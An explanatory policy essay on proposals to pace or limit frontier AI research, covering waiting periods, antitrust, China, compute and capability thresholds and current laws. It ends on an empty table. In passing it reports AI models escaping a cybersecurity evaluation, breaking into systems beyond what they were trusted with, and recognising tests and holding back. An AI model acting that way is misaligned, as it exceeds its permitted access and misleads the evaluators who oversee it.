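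For now the accord is only "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). None of those commitments limits research. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more positive and sees the accord as supporting steps like embedded evaluators across the industry.

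Anthropic's own promises go further. It has postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first long training run, from November to January at the earliest. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it has moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more are following. Staff have also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

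This resembles the reallocation IFP has in mind, except that no threshold triggered it. Amodei says no incident did either. Anthropic chose the date, the size of the move and the conditions for ending it, and it could reverse all of these choices.

### The speed limit

The November essay also outlines a law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' safety practices. A speed limit would slow recursive self-improvement. Finally, regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

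The speed limit is a waiting period, initially "perhaps 60 to 90 days", which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During this period, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Amodei wants to permit the ordinary ways AI already helps, such as writing code to filter data, but prevent a model from building its successor without any human involvement or understanding.

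Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, its staff won't use that model for research to make future models more capable, but they can use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the wait being 14 days rather than 60 to investor pressure to release new models. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

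Without a wait, a company can immediately use each new model to help develop the next one. A wait interrupts this cycle once per generation, so the delays add up. But researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so each wait sets them back by less than its full length.

Lifland has used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the total effect, as have Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The table shows the estimated delay to three milestones.

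| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These estimates share one model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. Still, 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Amodei hoped for one or two years. Lifland's median estimate is that postponing the pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the research continues, though this is probably a little too low.

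Lifland welcomes the waiting period and wants it to be longer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop, but he took the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h and the November one as a proposal to slow to 85.

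The wording also leaves room for evasion. A company might release a dozen small upgrades, none "significantly" better than the last, and never have to wait. Lifland's estimates are generous here because he applies the wait to every upgrade. In Anthropic's version, the wait starts when training ends, so read literally it doesn't cover a half-trained model that is already good enough to help. Embedded evaluators could notice either trick, but they could call it a violation only if a statute defined the terms more tightly.

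Another way to slow down is to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei is open to this but prefers to block training until safeguards are ready, because that gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. Blocking training requires someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about this. Lifland would still give the government the power to block training, because leaving the decision to the companies would be worse.

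### Companies outside the rule

Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This would spare small companies a lot of paperwork, but research at a laboratory some way behind the frontier would be unregulated, and evaluators would have no right to enter the laboratory.

Amodei's main hope for companies that haven't agreed to anything is a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because employees and customers want them. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well work on a rival in San Francisco that recruits from the same few thousand people, but it would have no effect on a classified military project.

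Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence over others when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. While Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, Anthropic was developing its models twice as fast as it had the year before.

Other critics distrust the company behind the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed the slowdown. A rule that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the terms.

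Congress could do so, although American legislation on AI has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, may still resist. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes exempting companies from liability for harm just because they complied with it.

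### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because they usually harm customers. An agreement to improve AI more slowly is open to this objection even if its purpose is safety. In September, Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

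AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or seeking protection from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is less hostile, but in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also describes several existing routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of legal protection.

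These replies don't fully solve Amodei's problem, because joint safety work is easier to defend than a joint slowdown. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, had already identified antitrust law as an obstacle to developers pausing together when tests reveal dangerous abilities. One version of that scheme would make the pause a legal duty. If Congress required every frontier company to wait 60 days, each would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals. This is a good reason to prefer legislation to an industry pact, apart from doubts about whether companies would keep their word.

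### Bringing in China

American legislation would not slow Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If a 60-day waiting period delayed American companies by about four months, the United States could adopt it alone and keep two to eight months of its lead, but alignment researchers would gain little time. A slowdown of one or two years would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.

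Amodei replies that the United States can restrain China in other ways, and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The November essay backs three bills that would tighten controls on chips and related technology. IFP also recommends stronger controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures to stop foreign companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Such measures might lengthen the American lead but could also make China less willing to negotiate.

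The two governments have begun talks but are far from agreeing to limit research. Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline would help after an accident like the one at OpenAI, if the government concerned chose to use it, but it wouldn't reveal a secret project. IFP wants the two countries to use their existing AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without China's cooperation.

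Supporters of pacing disagree about the order of these steps. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with domestic rules, although the group's own longer plan puts an international agreement first. Lifland would go further and pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

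## The case for leaving research free

People oppose research limits for different reasons, and many of them support other kinds of AI regulation. Some think society should prepare for dangerous AI instead of trying to stop people from building it. Others would regulate chips or harmful uses but not ideas. Still others fear the enforcement of a limit more than they fear the research.

### Resilience instead of restriction

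Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for preparing society in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave one asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth only because their measurements were poor, and better ones resolved the question.

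Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticise nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. Examples include requiring licences to build it and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nonproliferation overlaps with a ban on research but is not the same. A licensing requirement for building powerful models would restrict much frontier research, but a mathematician could still publish a better training method without a licence.

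Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), deals with research more directly. They warn that governments trying to enforce nonproliferation could end up controlling which AI research people may share. They also ask whether supporters of strong controls would restrict researchers' movement between countries. However, they don't oppose every limit. They call American export controls on chips "a modest intervention", and they think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

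In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit laboratory called STABL to study how society adapts to AI. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience to become the central defence.

When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies built resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They paid people to report security holes, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at issuing patches. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Free tools that find security holes have outperformed unaided experts for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

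Kapoor and Narayanan would treat biological weapons similarly. An attacker who gets instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. Unlike a research limit, these measures work just as well when the attacker's model comes from a secret project that inspectors never found.

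A limit could fail all at once if somebody discovered a much cheaper way to train models. Scher and colleagues at MIRI worry about such a discovery, so their draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude instead that nobody should rely on such a limit.

They also argue that nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. This is a good argument against trying to keep each new model in a few hands, but a much weaker one against the MIRI treaty. Open-weight models keep improving partly because the best closed models do. If a treaty halted that progress, open-weight models might catch up, but they would have nothing more advanced to copy.

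Narayanan and Kapoor reject the kind of calculation that MIRI uses to justify the treaty. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has comparable records or a precise model for extinction by AI. They argue that a 10% estimate is therefore just a personal judgement, and that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

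They are right that the estimates are poorly grounded. But not knowing the probability doesn't make it small, and almost any precaution against a new danger depends on beliefs that some reasonable people reject. The later essay adds that a restriction needs a stronger justification when it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm. This applies to a developer whose chatbot helps a terrorist, but not to one whose own system escapes and attacks people, since that developer is directly responsible.

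The July incident at OpenAI fits poorly with their view of misalignment. They expect organisations to test AI in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, so a system that behaves badly would fail early. But OpenAI's models broke into systems that the company hadn't trusted them with. The small amount of damage is some evidence for resilience, though it may only show that these models weren't very capable.

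Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their approach could backfire if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Most of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help in any case. Others, such as encouraging open model releases, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

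The STABL team is testing whether AI can improve itself. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers that AI agents had produced in open-ended AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with answers that are easy to check. These findings are evidence against full automation today, but a company can speed up its research without agents that write good papers, as Anthropic already has with people still involved.

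Resilience also has to be built before it can replace limits on research. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on it underwhelming and blame slow lawmaking and the number of agencies that would have to cooperate. Issuing an executive order against one company is much easier than protecting thousands of hospitals and schools. If governments neither limit dangerous research nor build resilience, society will be unprepared for the risks.

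### Limiting chips but not ideas

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about AI risk in a personal capacity, supports slowing AI development when safety requires it (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). But he thinks governments would find research far harder to restrict than computing power.

The main reason to leave research free is that ideas are harder to control than chips. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can seize, but a researcher can copy an idea for free, send it abroad in a message, or remember it after deleting the file.

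Checking ideas can also spread them, because an inspector has to read a training method to review it, whereas counting chips doesn't give the inspector any chips. Carlsmith imagines the United States asking an international body to approve its next model. The body would need to know how the model works, and if some of its staff secretly reported to China, American methods could reach a hidden Chinese project. A system for supervising research could therefore speed up covert research, even if everyone who set it up wanted it to succeed.

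One alternative is to check what people do with their chips. In IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour limits on the most dangerous activities, enforced with technology that protects trade secrets. For example, a chip could securely report which code it was running, or a power meter could show what kind of work a data centre was doing. But none of this technology is mature, and by what they call optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world are working on it.

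A drawback of leaving research free is that better algorithms make every hidden chip more useful. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given result halves about every eight months, which is close to the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues assume. The table shows how long an evader would take to match a leader who had stopped, at that rate and at Epoch AI's faster best guess.

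| Evader's share of the leader's computation | Time to catch up if needs halve every eight months | Time to catch up if needs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A little over 2 years | 1 year |
| 1% | About 4.5 years | 2 years |

These times are based on the assumptions that the evader gets the improvements and that algorithms keep improving as fast as before. A halt would probably slow research, but automation could speed it up again.

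Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could still control chips well enough to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, tightening the limits as algorithms improved. Those would also be the most valuable years, because alignment researchers would solve the easiest problems first. Carlsmith doubts such a regime could last for decades. Leaving research unrestricted is therefore less risky during a short slowdown than during MIRI's proposed halt, which MIRI expects to last for decades.

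Controls on chips can threaten liberty too. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* is an essay by an expert who played a leading role in advising the American government on chip exports. It challenges the comparison with uranium, which Aguirre and others use. Large quantities of uranium are used mainly for bombs and electricity, and a government can monitor power stations without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work for many people, so a government that wants to prevent the dangerous kinds may have to look at everyone's work.

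The essay's author spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The author still accepts some export controls and rules requiring chip sellers to know their customers. The privacy objection is strongest against proposals to supervise how people use chips and weaker against counting the chips in large data centres, although a count alone won't reveal a banned training run.

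### Fear of the limit itself

A ban on research would require much closer surveillance than a limit on chips would. MIRI's draft already includes interviews with researchers and tracking of where they work. That might be tolerable for a few hundred people at well-known companies. But a government that wanted to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would have to monitor far more people, including their private conversations and computers. Carlsmith calls the necessary apparatus "extremely scary", even if AI helped protect people's privacy, and much worse than what chip controls would need.

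Legitimate research would suffer as well. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that safety research and capabilities research are almost inseparable. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on human feedback to make them more helpful and less harmful. This was alignment work, but it also turned erratic text generators into products that millions of people wanted. Under a ban, someone would have had to decide whether to allow this training. Belrose expects that requiring government approval would slow safety research substantially, much as drug regulators slow medical research.

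Belrose also argued that a pause would leave safety researchers with models no more powerful than GPT-4, and that alignment research had achieved little when researchers had no capable models to study. This argument, like Amodei's similar one about 2023, is weaker now that researchers can study dangerous behaviour in existing models. They could learn a lot from those models even if nobody built a more capable one for several years.

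Fist and colleagues report that Nvidia led a letter supporting open-weight models on the ground that they help science. Outside researchers can examine and modify an open model in ways that a company rarely allows with a closed one. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells chips to people who run open models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, only those companies' employees will have the access that much safety research needs.

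Licences would also give those companies more power. A large company can afford lawyers and audits that a start-up can't, and with fewer competitors, more of the economy would depend on the same models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A flaw in a dominant AI model could expose every application built on it.

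Karpf criticizes Anthropic partly because Amodei wants the government to require the whole industry to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already uses, a rule that would cost Anthropic less than its rivals. However, Karpf wants stronger government regulation, not unregulated research.

The greatest fear is that the people enforcing a limit would use it to take permanent control. Belrose believes that a worldwide pause would need something close to a global government, and that the risk of permanent tyranny would outweigh any gain in safety. Belrose also rejects a partial pause as ineffective, which makes the case against a pause harder to answer.

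Carlsmith shares some of this concern but distinguishes between national and international rules. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and a national AI regulator could likewise approve models without controlling them. A neutral regulator for the United States and China would be harder to find. The two countries might merge their projects, or one might enforce the limit through military superiority. Either outcome would put extraordinary power in very few hands. But an unrestricted race could do the same if one company or country got far enough ahead, so Carlsmith doesn't think the danger clearly counts against restraint.

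Carlsmith also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, either because only the democracies slow down or because an international system for approving models makes them share their methods. Carlsmith thinks supporters of restraint have been too unwilling to admit this.

Waiting can also make enforcement more intrusive. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* points out that training keeps getting cheaper, so a government that lets the technology spread now and tries to control it later will have to watch many more people. Someone who cares mainly about civil liberties might therefore prefer an early limit on a few large data centres, if it prevents a stricter one later.

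Every limit also delays the benefits of AI. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent those deaths, but building one today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. For people alive now, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, which is 0.75% of the 80% chance of success. Carlsmith puts the necessary reduction at 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on the assumptions, and thinks safety research could easily achieve that for at least a few years.

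Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a higher death rate of 2.5% and considers only people alive today. Bostrom finds that a delay of a few years may be justified but a delay of a decade or more is not. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and would accept a longer wait. Both arguments depend on how large the risk is and how quickly it falls, so neither supports leaving research completely free. They count against continuing a halt after safety research has stopped making progress.

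Finally, a limit could make progress more sudden when it ends. Belrose notes that the performance of graphics chips for a given price doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, chips would offer 16 times the performance for the same price after a ten-year halt on software alone, and developers could use that whole improvement at once. MIRI's draft avoids some of this by restricting chip design, but this bans still more research.

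### Do bans drive research underground?

Many people object that a ban would push AI research out of sight. Belrose's version is the clearest, and the argument has four premises:

1. After a ban, some researchers and their backers still want to continue.
2. They can still get the chips, staff and methods they need.
3. The authorities can't find them or have no power to stop them.
4. They are less careful than the people who obey the ban.

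If all four are true, the remaining research will be in less careful hands. But the world won't necessarily be more dangerous, because there may be much less research left. Anyone arguing that a ban makes things worse also has to show that the evaders would progress quickly enough to outweigh the loss of everyone else's work.

The first premise is almost certainly true, given how much money and military power AI could bring. The second depends heavily on who joins the ban. Belrose assumes that only some countries join, so an illegal laboratory in one of those countries could train its models on computers abroad. Some of the least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. A ban in California alone would be easy to evade this way. If the countries that make and host most of the world's chips all joined, an illegal laboratory would have far fewer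 places to train its models, unless it needed very few chips.

The third premise holds for foreign companies outside the ban no matter how good detection is, because they don't need to hide. Belrose also expects legal laboratories to exploit gaps in the rules, for example by building models that stay under a size limit but use their parameters more efficiently.

The fourth premise is plausible for private groups. A company that takes safety seriously is more likely to obey the law, and a group in hiding can't invite outside evaluators. But a secret government project might be quite careful, especially if its leaders feared losing control of the system. It would still lack most of the independent criticism that helps researchers notice their mistakes.

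Supporters of a ban reply that making AI research illegal takes away much of what makes it productive. A hidden company can't sell a chatbot to the public or openly raise billions of dollars from investors. Its staff can't publish their results or use them to get a better job, so few ambitious scientists would choose a career there. Researchers also usually build on one another's discoveries, but when a secret group can't share what it finds, the others have to find it for themselves. For these reasons, some people who fear superintelligence would be glad to see AI research go underground.

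Carlsmith agrees that a government that seriously enforces a ban at home can deter most people, and points out that governments already prohibit some research on chemical and biological weapons. The incentives to break a ban on AI research would be stronger, and the work might be easier to hide. Even so, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a committed government could restrict both chips and algorithms within its borders.

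This reply is much weaker when a state runs the secret research. A government can pay for the project from its military budget, offer scientists secure careers, and honour them in private. It can also read everything researchers elsewhere publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. Carlsmith worries that if rival governments could verify each other's chips but not each other's research, each would expect the other to keep improving algorithms and would do the same. This might happen even if both believed the research could end in extinction.

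Automated AI research would weaken the reply for private groups too, because a capable model could replace many of the people a hidden team couldn't recruit, though the team would still need chips to run it. To keep hidden teams small, a ban would therefore have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which brings back the problem of monitoring what everyone does with their computers.

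## Can a line be drawn that tracks danger?

Nothing directly measures how close a project is to an AI that could design a pathogen or run a research laboratory without people. So lawmakers who want to restrict dangerous research have to pick something they can measure and hope it rises with the danger. They can measure the computation used in training, test what a model can do, or restrict certain kinds of research.

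| Basis of the line | What it measures | When anyone can know | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | FLOP in the training run | Before training starts | Misses efficient small models, catches large harmless ones |
| Tested capability | Performance on chosen tasks | After at least part of the training | Misses abilities that the test didn't bring out |
| Category of research | A project's purpose and likely result | When somebody proposes the project, though the result is still a guess | Misses surprises, catches ordinary work that looks similar |

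### Counting computation

Most proposals draw the line at an amount of computation, which developers have to plan and reserve months before a large training run. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses this lead time. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a developer must notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training begins.

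Choosing a compute threshold is harder. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for international agreements and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The people behind these proposals mostly agree about the danger, so the ten-thousandfold spread suggests that their view of the danger doesn't determine where they put the line.

The argument for counting FLOP depends on scaling laws, the regular patterns in how models improve with more computation. These are observations, and no theory guarantees they will continue. They also predict a model's average performance much better than any particular skill. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier in 2025, took only about a hundredth of the computation of Grok 4.

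Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Many recent models give better answers when they use more computation to answer a question, which counts as inference. Scholefield and colleagues report a dispute over whether a threshold should include inference. Leaving it out lets a company stay below the line and make up the difference with more computation per question. But if inference is included, nobody can calculate the total in advance, because it depends on how much people use the model.

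Some researchers would add other measurements, such as the number of parameters, the quality of the training data or the design of the model. The number of parameters is easy to count but mostly increases with computation, and there is no agreed way to score data or design. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work the review cites, see computation as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. This seems the best use for it, because a harmless model caught by the filter would be evaluated rather than banned.

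### How a computation line drifts

A fixed threshold allows more capable models every year. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume. After three years, a legal run would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, 27 times the cap. That is about a twentieth of the computation used to train Grok 4, so a model at that level might be tolerable.

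At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, the same cap would allow the equivalent of 10^27 FLOP, twice the computation used to train Grok 4. The table shows how much computation a model at the cap would need today, including figures for both ends of Epoch AI's range.

| Annual fall in the computation needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
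| Threefold (Scher and colleagues) | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Tenfold (best guess) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Fiftyfold (high end) | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^29 |

A treaty would probably slow these rates, but the highest and lowest figures after three years differ by a factor of more than 15,000. With that much uncertainty, nobody could responsibly write a schedule of future thresholds into a treaty, so somebody has to keep measuring and adjust the threshold.

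Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed that member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while Heim and Koessler suggested a review as often as every couple of months. If the effective computation of a legal run grows tenfold a year, it grows about 1.5 times in two months. A regulator with delegated powers could probably manage the faster schedule, but two rival governments that each hold a veto probably couldn't.

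Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. To keep blocking the same capability for three years at the tenfold rate, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do a run of that size in less than a day at their rated speed, and the MIRI draft lets anyone do one without asking permission. Each reduction also increases the number of people who could break the rule. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a policy stops working.

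The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, illustrates the problem. It set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for its strictest duties on models. Its preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that regulators should supplement it with capability tests. The threshold has not changed in the two and a half years since, but the computation needed to match a 10^25 FLOP model of 2024 has fallen to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the threefold rate, or 3 × 10^22 at the tenfold rate. The lower figure is below even the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as a guide to which models count as general-purpose.

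Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown, so the same threshold also covers many more models. Whether it should go down or up depends on its purpose. A law aimed at a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, needs a lower threshold each year, while a law aimed at the few companies doing the most advanced work needs a higher one. People often treat these as the same goal, and nearly the same threshold does serve both for a year or two after a law passes.

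### What a test can establish

A capability threshold doesn't drift in this way, because it refers to the ability itself, however the developer achieved it. Developers already test models for skills such as hacking, deception, help with weapons and AI research. However, these tests can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

A model's score depends partly on the prompt, the tools it can use, the time limit and the number of attempts. A model that could break into a test server 1% of the time would still fail 50 attempts in a row about 60% of the time, but an attacker who ran it 1,000 times would almost certainly get in. Those 50 attempts also test only one set-up. The same model might succeed without any further training if somebody later gave it better tools or ten times as long.

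To establish an upper limit on a model's ability, evaluators would have to try every set-up that anyone might use in future and think of every dangerous skill worth testing. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently serve a "certification" function.

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before. A model that recognises a test might hold back, for example because its training rewarded it for appearing harmless. Giving the model more attempts reduces the effect of bad luck, but doesn't help if it holds back every time. Briefly training the model on the task tends to bring out hidden skills, but evaluators need to know which skill to look for.

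Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it took to be part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI's models also escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation. So with a capability threshold, somebody has to build the dangerous model and encourage it to do something dangerous before anyone learns that it has crossed the line.

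Luca Righetti, another researcher in the review, is more worried about the opposite error. A model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon, so a high score may not justify any intervention. Righetti would design tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon with a model's help. Righetti also thinks a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe. This is reasonable if the test is demanding and the model performs at its full ability, but much less so if the model detects that it is being tested.

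Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator must prove that a model is dangerous before stopping it, tests can sometimes provide that proof. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Tests alone can't provide that for a very capable model, so a licensing rule that required it might amount to a ban on such models until somebody finds another kind of evidence.

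### Anthropic's threshold decision

Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for a dangerous result. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on the effects it had observed from current models.

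A year earlier, the company had instead concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 could not fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Its report on the model, cited in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), added that models with better supporting software might not be far from doing so.

A threshold that includes expected effects is attractive because one based only on observed effects will tend to apply after the company already has the faster research. But an inspector can't check a forecast the way they can check a FLOP count. Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion in August or the following March, and an outsider could not easily have called either date wrong. The evidence that summer was mixed. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested a faster trend since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's did not. METR's finding that development had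 accelerated came only five days before the filing.

Anthropic also had legal reasons to disclose risks early, because it was about to sell shares to the public. Crossing the threshold triggered no legal limit on its research. If the law had required a halt, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to forecast less capable models. A legal threshold based on expectations would therefore need an outside forecaster with access to the same internal data.

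### Restricting kinds of research

Restricting certain kinds of research could stop dangerous work before there is a model to test or a large training run to measure. Reviewers would judge each project by its purpose and likely findings. They would often guess wrong, because researchers themselves don't know what they will find.

Google researchers, for example, introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper about machine translation. A panel that allowed research on particular applications, as the MIRI draft does, would probably have approved the project. By the time anyone saw how widely the method applied, it was public. A panel strict enough to stop the project would also have had to stop much ordinary machine learning research.

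IFP's proposal to restrict automated research activities might be easier to apply than a test of whether a project will significantly advance AI towards superintelligence. It separates software engineering, where AI models write the code for experiments, from "research taste", where they choose which experiments are worth trying. A rule could let AI agents write the code but require a person to choose the experiments. But a manager could technically comply by approving 500 proposals from AI agents each morning, so the rule would also need to define what counts as a real decision.

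Another option is to base the line on the share of research tasks that AI performs. IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. But this share is hard to measure because a company can divide the same work into ten tasks or a thousand.

A combination of these measures would work better than any one alone. A FLOP count can identify large projects in advance, tests can reveal some of the dangerous small ones, and research controls can slow the drift. But each added measure gives more officials more discretion, which many opponents of limits fear.

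### Who the current laws cover

The main laws in Europe and the United States require developers to assess and manage risks, and in some cases to report incidents, but none of them bans a training run or a type of research. Their thresholds determine which developers have these duties, and a future limit would probably start from the same definitions.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks, even if the model is open-source. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. The criteria for this in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

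Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Pistillo points out that the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This promise is probably the closest thing to a research limit in these laws, although developers assess their own models.

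California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold, and Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

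| Law | Computation line | Revenue line | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
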